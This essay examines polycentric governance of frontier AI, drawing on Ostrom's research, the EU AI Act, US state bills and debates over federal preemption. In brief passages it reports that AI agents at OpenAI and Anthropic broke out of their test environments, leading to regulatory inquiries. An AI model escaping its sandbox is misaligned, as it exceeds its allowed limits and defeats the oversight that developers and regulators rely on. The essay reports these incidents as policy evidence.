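# How multi-centred policymaking shapes the governance of frontier AI

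## What multi-centred policymaking means and who makes decisions on frontier AI

In polycentric, or multi-centred, governance, several bodies decide independently on the same matter and adjust to one another. Political scientists developed the idea for American cities in the 1960s. It also fits the governance of the most capable AI models, because no single body writes the rules for them. The US Congress, state legislatures, the European Commission, courts, standards committees, auditors and the boards of the AI companies each decide part of what a developer must do, and they react to one another's decisions.

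A body counts as a centre if it can make a binding or consequential decision about frontier AI on its own authority. The same body is a venue for someone who brings evidence to it, such as a researcher with a worrying test result.

### Frontier models and the documents about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, American lawmakers have tended to use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover only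 developers above that threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The EU's AI Act regulates the wider class of general-purpose models and adds duties for the very capable ones.

Much of what outsiders know about frontier AI models comes from documents that the developers write. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The developer might promise, for instance, to hold back a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until stronger safeguards are ready. A system card is a report, published with a particular model, on its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is more demanding because it must give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A common source is information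 that several overseers depend on, usually because the developer supplied it, so a mistake in it reaches all of them at once.

### Many centres that take account of one another

A large American metropolitan area has counties, cities, special districts and state and federal agencies, all governing the same people. Mid-twentieth-century reformers thought such areas had "too many governments and not enough government". They wanted to merge these governments into one large unit with a single dominant centre, which critics nicknamed Gargantua. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) thought the reformers had judged the existing arrangement before studying it. They proposed to call it a polycentric political system, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

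Centres are formally independent if the law lets each decide without another's permission, which anyone can check in the statutes. How they behave towards one another has to be observed. They may take each other into account as they compete, sign contracts and cooperate, or use some mechanism to settle their conflicts. To the extent that they do these things, their behaviour becomes coherent and predictable, and only to that extent do they work as a "system" on the 1961 account. The 1961 text refers to "central mechanisms" for resolving conflicts, while a later reprint has "mediating mechanisms", which leaves more room for a polycentric system with no court or similar body above the centres.

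Later writers put more weight on shared rules. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, define it as many decision centres with limited and autonomous powers that operate under an overarching set of rules. McGinnis (2015), in *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, also requires overlapping areas of responsibility, but he accepts a common stock of laws, norms and shared understandings in place of overarching rules. He leaves good order out of the definition because nobody can presume it. This seems right, and it means that calling frontier AI governance polycentric does not imply that it is well ordered.

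A system with many centres that take no account of one another is merely fragmented. McGinnis calls the bare number of centres multiplicity and insists that a high number does not make a system polycentric. Within the United States, overarching rules exist because the Constitution ranks federal law over state law and the courts settle disputes. No comparable body of law binds both the United States and the European Union, but they share a vocabulary and some practices, such as outside testing and incident reports. That is probably enough for McGinnis to count them as part of a polycentric system, but probably too little on a strict reading of Aligica and Tarko.

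*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic answer. It argues that the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different actors, with no structure to connect them. The argument is strong for stopping a release, since an outside evaluator can examine a system and give warnings but do little else. It is weaker for rule-making, where the centres influence each other all the time, sometimes before anyone has used a legal power.

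Polycentric governance also differs from multi-level government, which concerns how power is divided among public authorities nested by territory, such as a city within a state within a federation. Polycentric governance also includes centres at the same level, such as two neighbouring states, and centres outside the territorial hierarchy, such as an insurer or a company's board. These centres have their own authority, unlike a regional office performing a task that a ministry has delegated and may later take back. An arrangement can be both multi-level and polycentric. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser places AI governance among multi-level arrangements and also calls it polycentric because no single entity has the final say on all collective decisions.

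In international relations, a regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same broad issue with no hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in 2004, as Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) recount in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg and colleagues, 2023) concluded that global AI governance fits this description. Scholars have argued over whether the definition requires the absence of hierarchy, as Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. Geith and colleagues, whose earlier mapping Guey and colleagues build on, coded more than a hundred institutions and found little hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states belonged to all of the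 seven most important initiatives, and that about a hundred belonged to none.

The term "regime complex" is too narrow for frontier AI because it leaves out state attorneys general and company boards. Yet Chesterman points out that a small number of private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen international instruments and institutions from 0 to 5 for their formal structure (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership). Only the EU AI Act, a regional statute, scored 5. A regime complex is best seen as one part of the polycentric whole, and for now it has the least power of any part to compel action.

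### Who can order what

The table gives the main kinds of centre. The speeds are rough and vary a good deal from case to case.

| Centre | What it can order | Whom it binds | How fast it moves | Who may address it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National legislature (US Congress) | Duties and penalties within the constitution; the displacement of state law | Companies, federal agencies, states | Months at best, often years | Anyone by letter; committees choose their witnesses |
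| Executive agency (US Federal Trade Commission) | Documents, penalties or an end to a practice, within the powers a statute grants | Firms that fall under the statute | Weeks for an inquiry, far longer for a rule | Anyone, through complaints and public comments |
| US state | Safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers that do business there, unless federal law displaces the rule | Often one legislative session | Residents, experts, witnesses at hearings |
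| State attorney general | Documents and testimony; penalties through a court | The company under investigation | Weeks to open a case, years to finish one | Residents, employees, other officials |
| The EU's AI Office | Information and corrective measures; fines through the Commission | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Weeks for a request, longer for an investigation | Individuals and organisations with a complaint; its expert panel |
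| Standards body | Nothing by itself | Nobody, until a law, contract or court relies on the standard | Years | Technical experts, usually through national member bodies |
| Court | Damages, an order to stop, the end of an invalid law | The parties; lower courts follow its reasoning | Days for an emergency order, years for a judgment | Parties with a legal stake; others through supporting briefs |
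| Company board | A halt to training or release; the dismissal of the chief executive | That company alone | Hours or days | Executives and shareholders; outsiders have no right to a hearing |
| Auditor or insurer | An auditor can refuse a clean report; an insurer can set conditions or refuse cover | Clients, by contract | Weeks to months | Clients; others informally |
| International panel | Nothing; it publishes assessments | Nobody | Months | Mostly governments and scientists |

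Some of these bodies count as centres only because a decision can have consequences without being an order. A standards body, for example, cannot order anyone to do anything, but its delays can help postpone the date when legal duties apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The reasons they gave were the late arrival of standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

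Courts can similarly draw on documents written by others. In a negligence case, a court measures the developer against a standard of care, the level of caution it expects of a reasonable actor. To determine that level, a judge may look to technical standards or the safety frameworks of rival companies.

Policymaking bodies moved at different speeds in 2026. The AI Office gained its power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI met for the first time in July and published its first thematic brief on 21 September. Connecticut's legislature held a committee hearing on a broad AI bill on 4 March, and by 7 May a technology trade group was asking the governor to veto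 it, though he signed it. Congress has been slower. Four months after the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Trahan had published an outline of a rewritten version but not the full text. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still think the states may move faster.

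The limits of each centre's authority are not fully settled. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The public record shows no court ruling on this question yet. The authority of the US Federal Trade Commission is also disputed. In July, it voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law implicitly displaces a state law such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to displace state law at all.

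Centres of policymaking differ as much in the access they give outsiders as in their authority. In the EU, individuals and organisations can use a complaint tool for AI systems within the AI Office's remit, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Outsiders also have less direct access through two advisory bodies. Advice from the Scientific Panel of independent experts informed some of the AI Office's questions to developers. The Advisory Forum elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views in November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company board can stop a release faster than any other centre, but it offers outsiders no comparable access.

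### Six ways in which one centre changes another's decisions

Mutual adjustment sounds abstract, but most of it takes one of six forms.

- A lawmaker copies text. The FRONTIER Act has the same 10^26 threshold as HB 286, a frontier AI bill from Utah, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
- A legislature cites a standard. The AI Act presumes that a company complies with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested.
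- A centre delegates. Providers of very capable models must bring in outside experts to test them under the AI Act, so part of the checking passes to people who are not officials.
- A higher authority overrides a lower one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.
- Someone sues, or threatens to. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on suits from the AI company xAI and the US Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
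- A centre passes on information. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three similar incidents, later four, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

The same number appearing in two laws is weak evidence that one was copied from the other, since both drafters can take it from the same older law. Gasser offers better evidence that lawmakers borrow from each other. He describes a "remarkable degree of cross-pollination" through conferences, committees and informal calls, and mentions that members of the US Congress have talked with one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act.

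Regulators also learn about incidents through unplanned channels, such as the press. On 6 November 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the companies had been filing incident reports. Even so, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits the value of a reporting duty because companies can report only what they have noticed.

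Federal efforts to override state AI laws have so far mostly remained attempts. In the year after December 2025, the main federal moves against these laws were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast observes that none of them was a statute, but they may still have had effects. The executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Two months later, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force and does not fit neatly under any of the six headings, though a threat to sue is the nearest. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the bill's failure, because bills die for many reasons. The bill's sponsor,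 Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

### Three positions and where they part

Supporters of several independent centres argue that separate authorities can try different rules, learn from one another and catch problems that one of them misses. Others want a single set of rules for developers because they think conflicting requirements are expensive for developers and add little safety. A third group wants government to set the goals and license private verifiers to audit or certify developers.

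Advocates do not always fall into one camp. At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wanted a harmonised national approach and said that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was not an aim in itself. Alan Butler of EPIC also wanted Congress to lead, provided that federal law matched the strongest state protections. Much of the disagreement between Schruers and Butler is about the kind of preemption. A federal floor lets stricter state rules stand, whereas a ceiling bars them, so a national law with a floor still leaves several centres making policy.

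Much of the disagreement is about facts. If separate lawmakers arrive at similar rules anyway, the patchwork is less of a burden than the trade groups fear, and a single rulebook has less to fix. If their rules diverge, a developer faces duties that it may be unable to meet at the same time. The positions also differ on how much standards bodies, courts and boards can do. A centre that formally exists but never stops or changes anything adds little to the case for having several, and licensed verifiers look more attractive if public bodies lack the skill to check a frontier model themselves. Another open question is whether several overseers catch more problems than one. They might if they look at different evidence, but the additional overseers may add very little if they all read the same system card.

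## The case for several independent centres

Supporters of several independent centres think rule-makers are likely to make mistakes. Regulators have little experience with frontier AI, and nobody can say with much confidence which rules would prevent a serious accident. Supporters conclude that no single body should do all three jobs of choosing the rules, checking that developers follow them and deciding when to intervene. Their position owes most to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied police forces, fisheries and irrigation systems and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009. Her husband, Vincent, co-wrote the 1961 paper on metropolitan government. She died in 2012, and others have applied her ideas to frontier AI.

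### Four arguments

The arguments reach the same conclusion from different premises, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

- Experiment: Any new rule may fail in ways that nobody foresaw. A single authority tries each rule on everyone at once and has nothing to compare the result with, while several authorities can try different rules side by side. So several authorities will find good rules sooner and make smaller mistakes on the way.
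- Local knowledge: Good rules depend on facts about particular places and people. Those closest to the activity have these facts, and a distant authority gets them late or never. So the people closest to the activity should make at least some of the rules.
- Redundancy: Every overseer fails sometimes. If overseers fail independently of one another, they will rarely all fail at once. So oversight is more likely to continue if there are several of them.
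- Resistance to capture: A regulated company has good reason to win over its regulator, so that the regulator ends up serving the company. Winning over several bodies with different staff and funding is harder than winning over one. So several bodies are more likely to stay honest.

Ostrom used fisheries along a coast to illustrate redundancy in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*. If one rule change in ten fails, a single agency's changes will fail along the whole coast one time in ten. Three authorities that fail independently will all fail together only one time in a thousand. (She gives one in a hundred, which is the right figure for two authorities.) Her argument requires that the authorities be genuinely independent and the fisheries separable enough that a mistake in one leaves the others intact.

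Protection against capture is not among the six advantages of local control that Ostrom (1999) listed, and her list of limits includes "local tyrannies", in which a leader or small elite changes rules only to benefit itself. The argument that several centres guard against capture is closer to the constitutional idea of separated powers. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses that idea to propose checks and balances among people, the state, companies and the more powerful AI systems, which it counts as a fourth social actor because of their effects on society. The proposal explicitly presupposes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

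### The police studies

In the 1970s, US national commissions repeatedly recommended abolishing most small police departments, on the theory that larger forces would give better service for less money. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarised a series of studies that tested this theory.

The researchers looked for places that were similar except in the size of their police force. Near Indianapolis they chose three independent towns, Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence, each with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 officers. Next to each town was a similar neighbourhood served by the Indianapolis police, a force of more than 1,100 officers. All six areas were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses. The researchers asked residents about their experiences and what they thought of their police. They preferred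 surveys to official crime figures because departments record crime in different ways and may change their methods when they are being evaluated.

The large force did not do better on any of the indicators. The residents it served were more often victims of crime, received help less often and reported slower responses. The results on cost were less clear, because the towns provided better service but also spent more, at about $12.76 per resident compared with about $10.72 in the city's matched neighbourhoods.

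Colleagues repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and found the same pattern in the quality of service. Police stopped residents at almost identical rates in each matched set of neighbourhoods, which is evidence against the idea that small forces were popular because they were lenient. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker studied Black neighbourhoods, whose residents were among the least satisfied with the police. They compared two poor villages near Chicago with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. According to Whitaker and colleagues, Chicago spent about 14 times as much per resident, but residents of the city neighbourhoods reported no better experiences and rated their police slightly lower.

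A larger study in St. Louis covered 44 neighbourhoods. The table gives the percentage of neighbourhoods that did better than the average of all 44, by the size of the force that served them.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More residents received help from the police | 33% | 67% | 36% |
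| More residents said that police responded very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Medium-sized forces did best on several measures, and the largest did best on mistreatment. The smallest group had only nine neighbourhoods, so one neighbourhood changes that group's figure by 11 points and small differences mean little. The studies make a good case that merging police forces would not have improved neighbourhood policing, but they give much less support to the idea that smaller is always better.

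They are also limited evidence about frontier AI, because each neighbourhood had one main police force. The researchers compared small forces with large ones, whereas the question for frontier AI is whether several bodies should oversee the same few companies. They came closest to that question when they re-examined a national survey. The evidence went against having fewer forces when they counted forces per 100,000 inhabitants, but it gave some support to mergers, especially on cost, when they counted the total number of forces.

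In later work on 80 metropolitan areas, Ostrom and her colleagues rarely found two police forces that gave the same service to the same people. Efficiency was higher where many forces patrolled, and also where only a few organisations ran the crime laboratories and radio systems. This may be the most useful finding for AI, because testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes rare skills and expensive equipment, which makes it more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling streets. Ostrom's evidence is therefore compatible with having only a few testing bodies serve many decision-makers.

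### Commons and the conditions for success

Ostrom's better-known work was about common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater. People are hard to exclude from these resources, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users would ruin such a resource because each ignores the harm to everyone else. He saw only two remedies, socialism or private enterprise. Ostrom et al. objected in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that scholars and officials had used Hardin's argument to justify central control, as if users could never change their own situation.

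A distant authority can miss what local people already do, as happened in Nepal's Chitwan valley. Engineers from the Asian Development Bank recommended a large loan for a dam to irrigate farmers' land. According to Ostrom, they had not noticed that the farmers already ran 85 irrigation systems, which gave most farmers three irrigated crops a year.

Maine's lobster fishery has both local and state rules. Groups of fishermen known as harbour gangs decide who may fish from each harbour and where, while the state sets size limits and protects females with eggs. When stocks fell very low in the late 1920s, the state backed up informal local enforcement by threatening to close the fishery. Stocks had recovered by the late 1930s. When Ostrom wrote, the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water to police 6,800 lobstermen and all the other fisheries. This is a good example of low-cost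 enforcement, although the harbour gangs had the state's authority behind them.

Ostrom could not find particular rules that separated the successful systems from the failures, so she looked for broader features and called them design principles. Among other things, the lasting systems had clear boundaries, let users help change the rules, kept monitors accountable to the users, punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely, and settled disputes cheaply. If a resource was part of something larger, they also had several layers of authority. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies of these principles in 2009 and found that about two-thirds supported them. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) builds the principles into a mathematical model of companies in which people and AI agents work together, but this work is theoretical and does not test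 whether the principles would restrain a frontier developer.

Learning from experiments also requires certain conditions, some of which frontier AI meets badly. Ostrom noted that trial and error gives slow feedback when an action's effects take a long time to appear. People also learn little if they start another experiment before they have understood the last one, which is a real danger when developers release new models every few months. Local systems also have to communicate, or each must repeat the others' mistakes.

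Learning between centres can undermine redundancy. To learn from one another, centres have to copy what works. The more they copy, the more likely they are to share blind spots, and then they no longer fail independently. A polycentric system therefore cannot have as much of both learning and redundancy as its supporters might like.

### How supporters apply the arguments to frontier AI

Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, breaks frontier AI governance into three parts. Standards say in detail what counts as "safe and secure enough". Incentives give developers a reason to meet the standards, and evidence lets competitors, governments and the public see whether they do. His case for several centres is mainly about incentives. He wants several independent "demand signals", or sources of pressure to meet a safety standard. Governments and companies could require compliance from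 the developers they buy from, investors could check for it before investing large sums, and insurers could charge safer developers less. Consumers could consult independent ratings, and governments could make compliance a condition of importing advanced chips.

A company that ignores its insurance premium may still fear a lawsuit, and another may worry more about losing a defence contract. With several signals, each company is likely to meet at least one that it takes seriously. This redundancy is fairly easy to get, because an insurer can add pressure without discovering anything that other overseers missed. But if every signal points to the same wrong standard, all the pressure pushes developers in the wrong direction. Brundage partly deals with this by asking for some divergence between standards, so that a minimum standard can exist alongside more demanding ones. He would still prefer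 a federal law with fines to a patchwork of state policies, and he lists several centres as a supplement to that law.

Brundage handles evidence in a similar way. Developers can publish some facts about their models, but they will show other material only to an outside assessor, who may miss something an employee knows. If whistleblowers are strongly protected, the absence of complaints is some evidence that employees know of no problems.

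Rosenbacke and colleagues are more interested in who can stop a developer. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to stop a project, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What follows once AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to review them?

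They set a fairly strict test for an answer. The answer must name a person, give a date and include a number that someone else could measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has done either.

Their most practical idea is to start with publication, then add contracts, and then laws. A single laboratory could begin next week, without anyone's permission, by publishing who holds each power to stop a project and keeping a record of important decisions. It would also publish how long it took to build each new system, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule about what must be finished before the next step. None of this requires the laboratory to slow down or reveal its technical methods. A contract would later give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, and a law would bind the companies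 that refuse to sign. In the meantime, investors, government buyers and hospitals could each ask a developer the same questions.

To support this gradual approach, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, from quarantine to bank supervision, and say that almost all of them began as one rule at one point. They chose the examples to illustrate their argument and did not sample failed attempts, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often a voluntary first step leads to binding rules. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

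State legislators base their case more on experimentation. Keith reported that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, compares states to laboratories because they can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. His bill would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He objects to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Rapid change in the technology does make a long freeze harmful, but it also gives states less time to find out whether a rule works before the models it was written for are out of date.

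### When the accident is neither local nor recoverable

The main objection is that bad rules in Ostrom's cases did less widespread and lasting harm than they might with frontier AI. If one harbour gang chose bad rules, its own lobster grounds suffered, and people could usually repair the damage. An accident with a frontier model may also harm countries other than the one whose rule failed, and it may be impossible to reverse. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that each of their older safeguards fits frontier AI badly in some respect, whether because of speed, borders or irreversible harm.

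One reply is that Ostrom intended her approach for global problems as well as local ones. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* notes that she recommended it for climate change, which is both global and hard to reverse, and adds further advantages such as competition and cooperation among decision-makers. However, her recommendation isn't evidence that the approach has worked on global problems.

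Irreversible harm is also a reason to distrust a single regulator. If the only regulator is too lenient, a dangerous model can pass its checks and no other body has the authority to object. With several centres, another may still reject the model. This argument supports having several centres for redundancy, which aims to prevent failures, but gives little support to having them for experiment, which accepts some failures in order to learn.

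The objection is also that developers may choose to answer to the weakest centre. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call this "regulatory venue shopping" and want countries to make their rules more consistent, partly to prevent it. How serious the problem is depends on what the centres control. A company that wants to sell a model in California, New York and the EU has to satisfy all three, so the strictest rule has a lot of influence. But the company can train and test the model in a single place with lenient rules. Venue shopping therefore threatens rules on sales less than rules on training and internal testing, where some of the worst accidents could begin.

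Ostrom's work suggests a remedy. She warned that a local group has no reason to limit its use of a large shared resource if it can't make outsiders do the same. In Washington State, a court decision in the 1970s led the state and 21 Indian tribes to manage the salmon fisheries together. Ostrom explains that the state's involvement made it safe for one group to adopt strict conservation, since the other groups were following the same practices. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a similar plan for AI, in which binding limits on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to agree would not be restraining itself alone. For frontier AI, this points to shared minimum rules that several centres can add to. Fiefia's division of labour goes some way towards this, since it leaves catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal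 government.

### Which arguments survive

The argument from experiment still holds for rules whose results appear quickly. States could compare forms of incident reporting, for example, by counting the reports they receive and checking how many contain something useful. But they cannot sensibly find the right limit for a catastrophic capability by letting some states get it wrong. Even the safer experiments work only if the states' rules differ, and finding out whether they do requires comparing the laws themselves.

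The argument from local knowledge is the weakest of the four when applied to rules about training. The people closest to a frontier model work for its developer, and a state legislature knows no more about the model than Congress does. Ostrom herself warned that local groups may lack scientific information. The argument is much stronger for rules about use, because a hospital can see when a model's advice goes wrong on its wards.

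Several overseers provide redundancy as long as they have different evidence or different powers. A second body that reads the same developer's report as the first can still refuse permission after the first has granted it, but it is unlikely to find an error hidden in the report. The agent incidents of 2026 are the evidence for judging how much this redundancy adds in practice.

Resistance to capture is probably the strongest argument for several centres, because it does not depend on accidents being small or reversible, but the evidence for it is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Enron, whose auditor depended on the company's fees, and to the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft. These cases show the danger of a checker that depends on the company, but not that a second overseer would have resisted capture. Rosenbacke and colleagues would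 pay supervisors from a pooled fund so that no laboratory could punish its supervisor by withholding money, but they admit that money is only part of the problem. Supervisors would still depend on the laboratory for access, and many people with the right expertise have worked for a laboratory or will do so later.

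## The case for a single rulebook

Each additional centre of policymaking gives developers another law to read and another report to file, creates another office that has to hire people who understand frontier models, and gives officials someone else to blame after an accident. Supporters of a single rulebook want one authority to set developers' duties for a whole country or, in some proposals, for the world. In the United States, these supporters include trade groups such as CCIA. Their main obstacle is the states, because a national rulebook would take away some of their power to make rules.

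### What one authority could do better

Critics of separate state laws usually complain that complying with them is expensive. At the December debate that Keith reported, Schruers said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use for those checks. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. He thought the costs would fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from the stricter states.

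The point about small businesses has little to do with frontier rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) imposes its heavier duties once a developer and its affiliates have spent $1 billion on AI development within three years. A company that spends that much can afford to file a second incident report. The cost argument is much stronger if state laws contradict one another than if there are merely a lot of them, because no amount of money lets a company obey two contradictory duties.

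A single authority is also easier to hold responsible. If one official could have stopped a dangerous release and did not, Congress and the public know whom to question. When a state regulator, a federal agency and an auditor share the job, each can plausibly blame the others. This advantage depends on the authority having the power to stop a release, since nobody can fairly blame an official who only receives reports.

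Few people are able to test a frontier model, and fifty state offices could not all hire them. A draft bill of June 2026 would have concentrated this work in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft gave CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of the rules on transparency and auditing. This fits Ostrom's finding that metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organisations ran the crime laboratories. But a state could use a federal laboratory's results and still write its own law, so scarce expertise is a better argument for one testing body than for one lawmaker.

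Finally, a single authority would end venue shopping, but only within its own borders. It would have to be international to stop developers from moving their training abroad.

### Evidence from international organisations

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to examine whether a single global institution should govern AI. They found that political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of getting countries to join weigh against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement.

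Their main example of a powerful central body is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with them. Environmental agreements have no such central body and have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing other chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

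Many separate bodies are also expensive to influence. Each needs its own machine learning experts, and civil society groups struggle to attend meetings all over the world. This complicates the argument that several centres resist capture. Cihon and colleagues agree that a single institution gives lobbyists a single target, but add that powerful actors are the ones who can afford to send representatives to every forum.

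Central bodies tend to be slow, especially when many countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% tariff cut in eight months. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986 and had 125 parties, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Strict rules also discourage countries from joining. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change gave it few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

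Forum shopping has helped some good causes. Supporters of a ban on landmines got their treaty by leaving a slow forum for a new one. Developed countries used the same tactic to move negotiations on intellectual property to organisations that suited them, over the protests of developing countries. Coordination can also happen without a central body, as when separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but that took decades.

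Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central institution could be beneficial, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They recommend first watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps in the rules.

Some of these lessons do not carry over to a single country. Congress already exists and can bind a state that disagrees, so it does not have to weaken a law to persuade Utah to join. But it still needs enough votes to pass the law, and the compromises needed to win them can weaken it just as much. The danger of locking in a bad design carries over almost completely. If Congress displaces state law and its own rules then fail, the states cannot fill the gap until Congress acts again.

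### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can displace state law in three ways. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. In conflict preemption, a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

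The reporting rule in HB 286, Fiefia's failed Utah bill, illustrates the differences. It would have required developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. Suppose Utah had enacted this rule and Congress then required developers to report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act would.

| Kind of preemption | What a court has to decide | Result for Utah's 15-day rule |
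|---|---|---|
| Express, with a ceiling | Whether the federal statute covers incident reporting | It falls, even though a developer could obey both laws |
| Express, with a floor | Whether the state rule is more protective than the federal one | It probably falls, because 72 hours is stricter; a 24-hour rule would stand |
| Field | Whether Congress left the states any room on this subject | It falls if Congress meant to regulate the whole subject |
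| Conflict | Whether a developer can obey both laws, and whether the state rule obstructs the federal one | It probably survives, because a developer can meet both deadlines |

Utah's rule could still fail the last test if the state published the reports, because the FRONTIER Act lets developers submit their reports confidentially. Keith reported that Butler, of EPIC, nevertheless thinks a strong federal law could leave direct conflicts with state law to ordinary conflict preemption.

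### From a moratorium to a bill

The first major attempt at preemption was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters put into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that in November President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace the states' separate rules.

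Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created the task force that challenges state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast. Butler replied in an article four days later that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order repeals nothing. The task force can only bring cases for courts to decide, but the loss of funding might deter a state before any court has ruled.

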